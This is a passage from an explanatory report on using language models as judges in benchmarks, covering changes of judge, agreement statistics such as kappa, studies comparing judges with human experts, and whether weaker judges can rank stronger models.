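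| Stored answers from | Old judge | New judge, constant shift | New judge, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 58 | 53 | 62 |
| C | 66 | 61 | 52 |
| Average | 58 | 53 | 53 |

Without the comparison set, D would seem to score only 3 points higher than C (69 against 66), after two earlier gains of 8, and people might conclude that progress was slowing. If the new judge is 5 points stricter on every model, D would score 74 on the old scale, which is another gain of 8. The apparent slowdown would then come entirely from the change of judge.

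In the last column, B and C swap places. Their average is still 5 points lower, so the same calculation again puts D at 74. But adding 5 to the new scores for B and C gives 67 and 57, while the old judge gave them 58 and 66. The conversion is off by 9 points for each model, more than the 8-point gain it is supposed to measure. D's score on the old scale is therefore unknown, and averaging over more models like these would not determine it.

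The operator should first have both judges grade the stored answers again, in case the swap in rankings was random. If the swap persists, the operator should drop the old scores and publish the new judge's scores for all four models (45, 62, 52 and 69). These scores are consistent, although the new judge may be wrong about B and C. If the old judge is still available, it can grade D too, which lets the operator show a complete line for each judge instead of joining half of one to half of the other.

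There is an intermediate case, in which a better judge stretches the scale. Suppose the old judge has *p* = 0.92 and *q* = 0.80, and the new one has *p* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.95. A model with a true score of 50 gets 56.0 from the old judge and 51.5 from the new one, while a model with a true score of 90 gets 84.8 and 88.7. No constant shift fits both, but a straight line does:

$$\text{old score} = 0.20 + 0.72 \times \frac{\text{new score} - 0.05}{0.93}$$

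An operator can estimate this line from the comparison set without knowing *p* or *q*, as long as the set includes models of different strengths and each judge's error rates are the same for all of them. The second condition often fails, so the operator should check the line on models not used to fit it.

The set also needs answers from the newest models as well as older ones. If it contains only old models' work, the operator has to assume that the two judges differ in the same way on stronger answers. In Zhang and Yang's test of GPT-5.4 and 5.5, the shift was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48-proposal test set but 0.73 on the other proposals. The safest time to build the set is while both judges are available.

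When the shift is simple, a small set of essays can be enough to correct or detect it. Sunkavalli simulated correcting each Sonnet judge with 100 human-graded essays. This removed the false 133-point decline on average, and 95 per cent of the simulated corrections were within 13 points. Comparing both versions of the judge on 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. The fifth, the 19-point Opus shift, needed about 100 essays.

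Errors accumulate when operators link each judge only to the one before it. Four successive links, each with an independent error of the size in Sunkavalli's simulation, would double the 95 per cent range to about 26 points. Linking every judge directly to the same permanent set of answers avoids this accumulation.

### What to publish with a new judge

Full rescoring is often affordable. LMSYS put the cost of evaluating a model on the first Arena-Hard at $25, so regrading all 36 models on its April 2024 leaderboard would have cost at most about $900. But rescoring requires the models' original answers, and if nobody kept them, they can't be generated again once the models have been withdrawn.

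A benchmark that changes its judge should publish:

- every evaluated model's stored answers, along with the baseline's, so that others can regrade them with any judge
- the exact version of each judge, its prompt and settings, and the date of the change
- both judges' scores for as many models as possible, including recent ones, and not just the average difference
- each judge's individual verdicts and full replies, with the results of running the same judge twice
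- the rules for ties and for replies that the program can't read, and how often each occurred

An experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang shows why the last item matters. Pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the program had counted any unreadable reply in the first round as a vote for answer A and had not saved the replies, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

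Existing benchmarks do parts of this. AlpacaEval stores both answers and the judge's preference for every instruction, has published leaderboards for several combinations of judge and baseline, and still lets people run the original version. LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer* lets people browse the verdicts from Arena-Hard v2.0.

A new name can also stop readers from comparing old and new scores by mistake. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 October, Arena renamed its score for how well AI agents use bash, a program for controlling a computer with typed commands, from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability". Arena also changed the score's formula and replaced the simple rules it had used to detect agents' mistakes with a language-model judge. The rules sometimes counted a search that correctly found nothing as a failure, and they missed some real errors.

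## Has agreement with human experts kept up as models improved?

The best-known figure for a judge's agreement with people, about 85 per cent, dates from 2023. Researchers have published many others since, using several different statistics, each of which can change even when the judge stays the same.

### Raw agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts match, does not reveal the judge's bias and includes matches that occur by chance. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with the experts on 95 of them while missing all five errors.

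Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. With $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that accepts 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones. When it grades a model with a true score of 60 per cent, it accepts 66 per cent of the answers and agrees with the experts on 82 per cent. If its verdicts were independent of the experts', both would accept an answer 0.60 × 0.66 = 39.6 per cent of the time and both would reject one 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 53.2 per cent, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or 0.62.

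Now suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, grades a much better model.

| True score | Agreement (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.0 | 53.2 | 0.62 |
| 95 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 0.34 |

Agreement rises because this judge is better at accepting good answers than at rejecting bad ones, and most answers are now good. Kappa falls because two graders who both accept nearly everything will agree by chance most of the time. A researcher would therefore conclude that the judge was improving if they tracked agreement, but getting worse if they tracked kappa. Reporting *p* and *q* separately avoids this problem.

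Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the evaluated models matches the experts' ranking. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of nine models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, Spearman's correlation, the most common version, is 0.98. Rank correlation ignores the scores themselves, so it cannot show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

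### What the 85 per cent counted

Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to MT-Bench questions. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA 13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. The table shows how often two graders agreed on the first question of each pair.

| | GPT-4 and a person (%) | Two people (%) | Random verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
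| Without ties | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| With ties | 66 | 63 | 33 |

The well-known 85 per cent agreement figure excludes comparisons that either grader called a tie and those where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. These exclusions removed more than a third of the votes. Corrected for chance using the rates in the last column, GPT-4's agreement is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

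Agreement also depended on how closely matched the two models that wrote the answers were, rising from about 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones. Leading models tend to be closely matched, so the 70 per cent figure may be more relevant to them.

Some of the disagreements were not clearly GPT-4's mistakes. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable 75 per cent of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34 per cent of the time.

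### Trivia answers in 2024

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested 13 judges on a task that leaves little room for subjective opinion: grading answers to trivia questions. Nine models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered 400 questions with known answers. In a preliminary test, individual human graders matched the majority human verdict 98.5 per cent of the time. The judges were 11 language models and two simple programs that searched each response for the reference answer.

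The researchers used Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled verdicts. Human graders scored 0.96 and the best judge, Llama 3 70B, scored about 0.88. Even judges above 0.80 gave some models scores up to 5 points away from the human score. Some judges with more than 90 per cent raw agreement were off by more than 10 points.

The rankings matched human judgment much better than the scores did. One of the simple programs accepted any response that contained a reference answer. Its pi was only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. The program's many mistakes affected the models in similar ways.

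### Twenty-one judges in 2026

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. It used the human votes from MT-Bench, the pairs from JudgeBench, and RewardBench's 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The table gives kappa for five of the judges, with their ranks in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
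|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth as a judge on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that all 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so a small difference could move a judge several places. Another is that MT-Bench records people's preferences, while JudgeBench has objectively correct answers.

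Newer judges improved on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same three judges scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. The people who voted on MT-Bench often disagreed with one another, so even a much better judge may not be able to agree with them much more. GPT-4's corrected figure from 2023, 0.49, was already close to the best 2026 result on MT-Bench, although the two studies treated ties and answer order differently.

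Norman and colleagues point out that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Much of the gap probably comes from how ties are counted. The 85 per cent figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement were one third, correcting for it would only reduce 85 per cent to a kappa of 0.775.

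The researchers switched off or limited the reasoning of most models that normally reason before answering, so those models might judge better in ordinary use.

### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

A judge should prefer the same answer whichever one it reads first. Norman and colleagues checked this for 17 of the judges.

| Judge | Verdicts that flipped on MT-Bench (%) | Verdicts that flipped on JudgeBench (%) |
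|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9 | 17.3 |

Each JudgeBench pair has only one correct answer, so if a judge's verdict flips when the answers are swapped, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong. GPT-4o-mini's verdict flipped on 38 per cent of pairs, so at least 19 per cent of its verdicts across both orders were wrong.

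Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, which is easier. But GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 flipped slightly less often on JudgeBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped little more than half as often. A judge that can work out which answer is correct has a reason to stick to it, whereas many MT-Bench pairs are close enough that the order of the answers could decide the verdict.

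Running a judge again with the answers in the same order does not reveal this problem. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet the answer in one position won about 69 per cent of the time, when each position should have won half.

The flip rates are far lower than GPT-4's 35 per cent in 2023, but that figure came from pairs of very similar answers, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

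### Thai bar examiners

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models give the same 15 law essays marks out of 10. Each grader received the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer. The researchers measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for numerical marks and more than two graders.

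Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Alpha here measures how consistent each group was, not how well the judges agreed with the examiners. Nearly all the difference came from one question, and on the other two combined, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

In three essays on the contested question, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law. The marking rules don't cover this case. One examiner gave the essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these essays an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.3, came close to the strict examiner. The three leading judges all noticed the missing section, so they differed from the strict examiner over how much it mattered.

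If the strict examiner was right, the three leading judges marked these essays more than 4 points too high, and their agreement with one another would have hidden the error. Choosing judges by their agreement with the average examiner would also tend to exclude any judge that marked as strictly as that examiner.

The judges did better when compared with the examiners one at a time. Claude 4.6 Opus's marks correlated at 0.59, 0.74 and 0.72 with those of the three examiners, whose marks correlated with one another at 0.61, 0.43 and 0.75. But all these figures are very uncertain because there were only 15 essays. The 95 per cent interval for the examiners' alpha ran from −0.09 to 0.71.

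Judges can also agree closely with one another while agreeing little with experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 language models on replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B agreed best with experts when comparing replies, but its average kappa with them was only 0.107. When it judged the replies' coherence, its kappa was 0.214 with the experts and 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B.

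### Judges that seem to beat the experts

Some recent judges agree with experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59. Weaker models had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. This suggests that a leading judge can assess current work, but Astra had also generated the ideas, so the result may not hold for ideas from other models.

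A judge can also look better than the experts because of how agreement is measured. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that judges agreed with the majority vote of human annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another, but warned that the comparison was uneven. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, while a comparison between two people includes the mistakes of both.

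Suppose three people each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80 per cent of the time, independently. Any two of them will agree 68 per cent of the time. Their majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time, so a judge that is also right 80 per cent of the time, independently of them, will agree with it about 74 per cent of the time. The judge's agreement rate is about 6 points higher than the rate between two people, although the judge is no more accurate than any of them.

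*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) replaced such comparisons with a matched human baseline. With this baseline, people did better overall than the judges on all three of its benchmarks, which include summaries of computer code.

### How long does a trained judge last?

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether judges lose accuracy as answers improve. They used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro. They determined the correct verdicts from answer keys, not human experts.

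Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, they fell into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems, and a stronger group that solved 42 to 50 per cent. The researchers paired right and wrong answers by the same model. They used the same questions for both groups, so harder questions could not explain a drop in the judges' accuracy. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer both when that answer was shown first and when it was shown second.

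Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B served as judges, before and after training on example judgements from GPT-4o. The training taught a judge to imitate judgements that reached the right verdict, to prefer them over judgements that reached the wrong one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), or to do both. The table gives the DPO results for DeepScaleR problems that were not in the training data.

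| Judge | Trained on answers from | Accuracy on weaker models' answers (%) | Accuracy on stronger models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No special training | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | Weaker models | 39.4 | 33.9 |
| | Stronger models | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | No special training | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| | Weaker models | 56.4 | 54.9 |
| | Stronger models | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | No special training | 40.8 | 38.0 |
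| | Weaker models | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| | Stronger models | 66.3 | 69.7 |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers. Across the three judges and three methods, the drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points. But judges without special training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so outdated training cannot fully explain the drop. The stronger models' wrong answers were probably harder to tell from their right ones. On MMLU-Pro, the trained judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

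Training new judges on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points on DeepScaleR. With DPO, the gain was larger than the original drop for all three judges. Imitation helped much less. Llama trained this way regained only 0.3 of the 4.1 points it had lost.

The new judges could still grade the weaker models' answers, performing between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. Retraining a judge for new models therefore does not have to make it much worse at grading old ones.

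The researchers also tried briefly continuing the old judges' training on the stronger models' answers. They conclude that this helps judges adapt, but it improved accuracy less than training from scratch did. On the stronger models' answers, the extra training added 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral, compared with 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 from training from scratch.

The judge's accuracy could fall even further on questions missing from its training data, where it was up to 10.2 points lower than on new answers to questions it had seen.

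Most public benchmarks use general-purpose judges, so the rows for judges without special training match them most closely. But the judges in those rows were small, and the stronger models they evaluated were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

| Source | Judges | Answers | Source of the correct verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Six models available in 2023 | 58 people, mostly graduate students | 85% agreement without ties |
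| Thakur and colleagues | 11 language models and 2 programs | Trivia answers by nine models | Human graders | Pi of about 0.88 for the best judge |
| Norman and colleagues | 21 models from 2024 to 2026 | MT-Bench answers from 2023 | MT-Bench's original voters | Kappa of 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 26 models | 15 law essays, 12 of them by people | Three bar examiners | Correlations of 0.59 to 0.74 for Claude 4.6 Opus |
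| Singh and colleagues | Three small trained models | Answers by models from 2024 and 2025 | Answer keys | Accuracy 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on stronger answers |
| *InsightPro* | GPT-6 Astra | Research ideas generated with Astra | Three experts | Correlation of 0.59 |

Even if every result were converted to kappa, this table would not show a trend. Lower agreement in one row than in another could come from a worse judge, harder questions, subtler mistakes in the answers or more disagreement among the experts. The choice of expert alone can make a large difference. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning experiments, the judge's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.82 with one expert's ranking and 0.58 with another's.

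Norman and colleagues' results do show that judges have improved at grading a fixed set of answers, at least on JudgeBench. But GPT-4o wrote those answers in 2024, so a judge from 2026 is grading work by a much older model. Benchmarks that keep an old judge instead use it to grade newer models.

### A grid of judges and models

To measure the trend, a study would test several generations of judges on answers from several generations of models. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage of bad answers that each judge rejects (*q*).

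| | Answers by 2024 models | Answers by 2025 models | Answers by 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 judge | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 2025 judge | 86 | 78 | 69 |
| 2026 judge | 91 | 85 | 78 |

Each row shows a judge doing worse as the answers improve, and each column shows newer judges doing better on the same answers. A benchmark that had kept its 2024 judge would have gone from missing 20 per cent of bad answers to 40 per cent. A researcher who always tested the latest judge on the latest models would see only the figures 80, 78 and 78, and might conclude that little had changed.

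All the models should answer the same questions, and experts should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them or when. Each year, the experts should also regrade some older answers to check whether their standards have changed. The study should report *p* and *q* for each combination, and how often the experts agree with one another.

Adding a judge requires no new human grading, because every judge can be compared with the same expert labels. Adding a stronger model requires much more grading, because fewer of its answers are bad. Measuring a *q* of about 80 per cent to within 5 points takes roughly 250 bad answers. To find that many, experts would have to grade about 600 answers from a model with a true score of 60, but about 5,000 from a model with a true score of 95.

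Existing studies cover parts of this grid. Norman and colleagues tested many judges on a single set of old answers, and Singh and colleagues tested the same judges on weaker and stronger answers, using answer keys. QEDBench compared several judges with experts on new proofs, but only in one round.

Machine translation may have the most complete data. WMT, an annual series of translation contests, has about ten years of human ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) shows, however, that organisers collected them by three different methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models were good at scoring whole translation systems, but that older measures using a reference translation did better on individual passages. Researchers could fill gaps in these data by running old open-weight judges on the stored translations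 from later contests.

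## Can a weaker judge still rank stronger models correctly?

Ranking models is easier than scoring them, because a judge's mistakes on single answers can cancel out over many comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared four models' summaries of 200 articles. Any two judges agreed only modestly on which summary was better (kappa between 0.29 and 0.52), but all four ranked the models in broadly the same order.

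Judges can also agree on the same wrong ranking, so a proper test has to compare their ranking with one based on known answers. Recent tests of this kind are the best evidence that a weak judge does not strictly limit what a benchmark can measure.

### How weak verdicts add up

Suppose a judge without an answer key compares two models, A and B, on the same questions. When only one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability *r*. When both are right or both are wrong, it picks at random. With $b_A$ and $b_B$ for the true scores, A's expected win rate is

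$$\text{win rate of A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (b_A - b_B)\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The random picks give each model half of the wins, so only the remaining questions separate the models. The more accurate model is right on more of those.

If *r* is above one half, the better model wins more than half of the comparisons, but a weaker judge makes its lead smaller and harder to detect. With true scores of 70 and 50 and *r* = 0.6, the better model wins 52 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting its lead then requires roughly 4,900 comparisons, compared with about 300 if *r* is 0.9.

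Real judges do not pick at random when two answers are equally correct. Suppose the answers are equally correct in 58 per cent of pairs, and the judge picks B's answer in 55 per cent of those because it is biased towards B's style. B then gains 2.9 points of win rate unrelated to accuracy. With *r* = 0.8, a 20-point lead in true score adds 6 points to A's win rate, so A still wins, but a 5-point lead adds only 1.5 points, so A loses. A style bias can therefore reverse the order of two models when their true scores are close, but not when they are far apart.

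### Five benchmarks as free-form questions

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether a weaker judge can rank stronger models correctly on five benchmarks with answer keys: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that each model had to write out an answer.

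The judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, saw pairs of answers without the answer key and picked the one it thought more likely to be correct. The researchers used these verdicts to estimate each model's Bradley–Terry strength, then counted the pairs of models that this ranking put in a different order from the ranking by accuracy.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs of models | Pairs in the wrong order | Share (%) |
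|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 66 | 4 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 351 | 26 | 7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 78 | 6 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 45 | 4 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 55 | 11 | 20 |

SimpleQA was the hardest test because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9 per cent of its questions. When it graded answers one at a time, still without the answer key, it put 38 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Comparing answers instead nearly halved that error rate. On the other four benchmarks, where gpt-oss-20b was a reasonably good solver, grading answers one at a time ranked the models slightly better than comparing them.

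The other four judges had mixed results on SimpleQA.

| Judge | Questions it could answer (%) | Pairs in the wrong order, comparing answers (%) | Pairs in the wrong order, grading one at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6 | 38 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8 | 15 | 17 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5 | 42 | 74 |

When Phi-4 graded answers one at a time, its ranking of the models was closer to the reverse of the true order than to the true order itself. The true order was based on accuracy and counted only the questions each model attempted, but Phi-4 marked 77 per cent of "I don't know" responses as incorrect. This penalised models such as Claude that often admit they do not know. The researchers removed pairs with unattempted answers from the pairwise test, so pairwise comparison may owe part of its advantage on SimpleQA to easier material.

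Gemma is the best example of a judge that gets the ranking roughly right and the scores badly wrong. It accepted 91 per cent of all attempted answers. The three most accurate models were right on 45 to 54 per cent of the questions they attempted, yet Gemma marked only about 1 to 2 per cent of their answers wrong. The three least accurate models were right on 4 to 11 per cent, and Gemma marked 8 to 22 per cent of their answers wrong. Gemma rejected few answers, but these came mostly from the weakest models, which was enough to rank them. Anyone who read its scores as accuracy would still have thought SimpleQA was nearly solved.

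These gaps in ability are wide, which makes the models easy to rank. Remeli and Hardt also dropped models within one point of another model's accuracy. When they put them back for GSM8K, raising the number of models from 27 to 41, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. However, a mistake at the bottom of the ranking lowers τ as much as one at the top, and the top matters most for measuring progress.

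### What the judge went by

In almost 58 per cent of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness. The rankings hardly changed when Remeli and Hardt corrected the strengths for style (length, headings, bold text and lists) and for whether a model came from the judge's developer.

Even when both answers were equally correct, the judge tended to prefer the one from the more accurate model. Rankings based on these choices alone put about 16 per cent of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

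One reason is a fault the researchers call *echo*, in which a model fails to stop after giving its final answer. It may repeat the last sentence over and over, or make up new questions and answer them. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65 per cent of the answers had some echo. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 98 per cent for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. To test whether echo affected the verdict, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers without it and added it to one answer in each pair. OpenAI's o3, as judge, preferred answer A 65 per cent of the time before the change, 29 per cent when echo was added to A, and 81 per cent when it was added to B. When only one answer was correct, echo made no clear difference.

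The ranking was partly right because weak models don't stop when they should, a visible fault that has little to do with the question. This helps a judge separate Qwen3 0.6B from GPT-4o, but it can't help separate two leading models without this fault.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found a related bias on mathematics problems. When one answer was right and the other wrong, judges tended to favour the answer from the model that was better overall, perhaps because better models write more convincingly. This bias pushes the ranking towards the correct order, but it also gives the better model wins for wrong answers, so it can exaggerate the gap between the models.

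### Comparing only correct answers

A benchmark that every leading model has solved might still be useful if judges can tell strong models from weak ones when both answer correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested this with judges older than the models they assessed.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, they defined the saturated part of a benchmark as the questions that the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered correctly. One of those three earlier models then acted as the judge. It saw two correct transcripts, usually including the models' reasoning and any tool use, and had to say which came from the more capable model. The researchers wanted to predict how well each new model would do on the harder questions.

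For example, on a physics question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system, Kimi K2 Thinking compared a brief correct answer by gpt-oss-20b with a longer one by GLM-5.2, a much stronger and newer model. It chose GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first, because that answer derived the result instead of recalling it. When it rated the answers separately, it gave both 6 out of 10. None of the four verdicts mentioned a small mistake in GLM-5.2's derivation, so the judge picked the stronger model without properly checking its work.

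To turn wins into a prediction, the method needs earlier models whose ability is already known. Comparisons among those models show how strongly the judge responds to a given difference in ability. Call this sensitivity *k*. If a new model beats a reference model of ability $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ in a share *w* of comparisons, its estimated ability is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

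The full procedure averages such estimates over several reference models and benchmarks, and pulls uncertain estimates towards the earlier models' average. The ability units come from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. On this scale, GPT-4 from June 2023 had a mathematics ability of −1.85, and Kimi K2.6, the best of the early 2026 models in the study, had 1.68.

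Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline. Rating transcripts one at a time did much worse than comparing them, with a mean squared error of 1.01.

The error did not grow as the new models' lead over the best earlier model increased. This was true in all four subjects tested (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), and no other method in the study achieved this. This result is the most direct evidence that a judge can assess models stronger than itself.

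There are several limits to this result:

- The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts record long sequences of actions.
- The method worked best one half-year ahead. For science ability in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with reference models and judges from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023.
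- Some "saturated" questions were still too hard for weaker models. When the researchers kept only questions that every model had solved, the error rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half.
- Extra questions did not always help. In mathematics in early 2026, the predictions got worse as the judge saw more of them, apparently because it kept making the same mistake.

### The judges that missed reasoning models

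The method failed badly in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the models to be assessed. With judges and reference models from late 2024, it underestimated all five reasoning models in mathematics, by 2.1 to 3.0 ability units. On the study's overall scale, the best mathematics model of early 2025, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was only 1.5 units ahead of the best from late 2024, so the underestimates were larger than the advance the judges were supposed to detect.

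The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three early 2025 models without such reasoning and 6.20 for the reasoning models. Over all eight models, it was 3.97, slightly worse than the 3.41 from assuming no improvement.

The long reasoning text might have confused the older judges. When the researchers hid it, the error fell to 3.37, a little over half its previous value, though with only five models this drop could be due to chance. The study does not establish what caused the remaining error.

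The formula shows how such an error can arise without changing the ranking. Suppose a new model is 3 units better than a reference model, and the judge's sensitivity *k* is 1. If the judge responded to the new model as it did to earlier ones, it would prefer the new model's transcripts about 95 per cent of the time. But the new model might be better mainly on hard questions, while its answers to easy ones closely resemble other models' answers. If the judge then prefers its transcripts only 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives a lead of 0.4 units. The new model still ranks above the reference model, but the estimate misses most of the improvement.

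### When verdicts alone determine the order

In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when judges' verdicts are enough to recover the models' true ranking without human labels or an answer key. They assumed an unlimited number of questions, so chance played no part.

For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the straight-line formula implies that one better-than-chance judge is enough to rank models correctly if *p* and *q* are the same for every evaluated model. If the judge treats its own answers differently from other models' answers, two judges and four evaluated models are enough.

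With three or more possible scores, the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct, even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average if the judge is accurate | Average if it gives half of the top answers a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
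| Model Y | 5 | 85 | 10 | 2.05 | 2.15 |

If the judge is accurate, Y is better. If it gives a 3 to only half of the answers that deserve it and a 2 to the rest, X actually had 60 top answers and Y had 20, so X is better. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which is better.

Some rankings from a finer scale may still be reliable. Vossler and colleagues tested how much rankings changed when they allowed the judges' error rates to differ across the models being judged. On MT-Bench, GPQA and a set of news summaries, the new rankings had correlations above 0.95 with the originals. The correlation was lower on Omni-MATH, at 0.86, where many models had similar scores, and on MMLU-Pro, at 0.77. The usual 95 per cent intervals, based on resampling the questions, understated this uncertainty. On MMLU-Pro, they contained a model's true rank only 47 per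 cent of the time.

### Why one result predicts reversal and another does not

Dorner and colleagues proved that a ranking can reverse, while Remeli and Hardt found good rankings, because the judge behaves differently in the two cases. In the reversal, the judge accepts only answers that match its own. Whenever one model is right and the judge shares the other's mistake, the judge picks the wrong answer, so *r* is zero. The win-rate formula then gives a model that is 10 points better a win rate of 45 per cent, so the reversal would still occur if the judge compared answers instead of grading them one at a time.

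Three of the conditions for a reversal can fail in practice:

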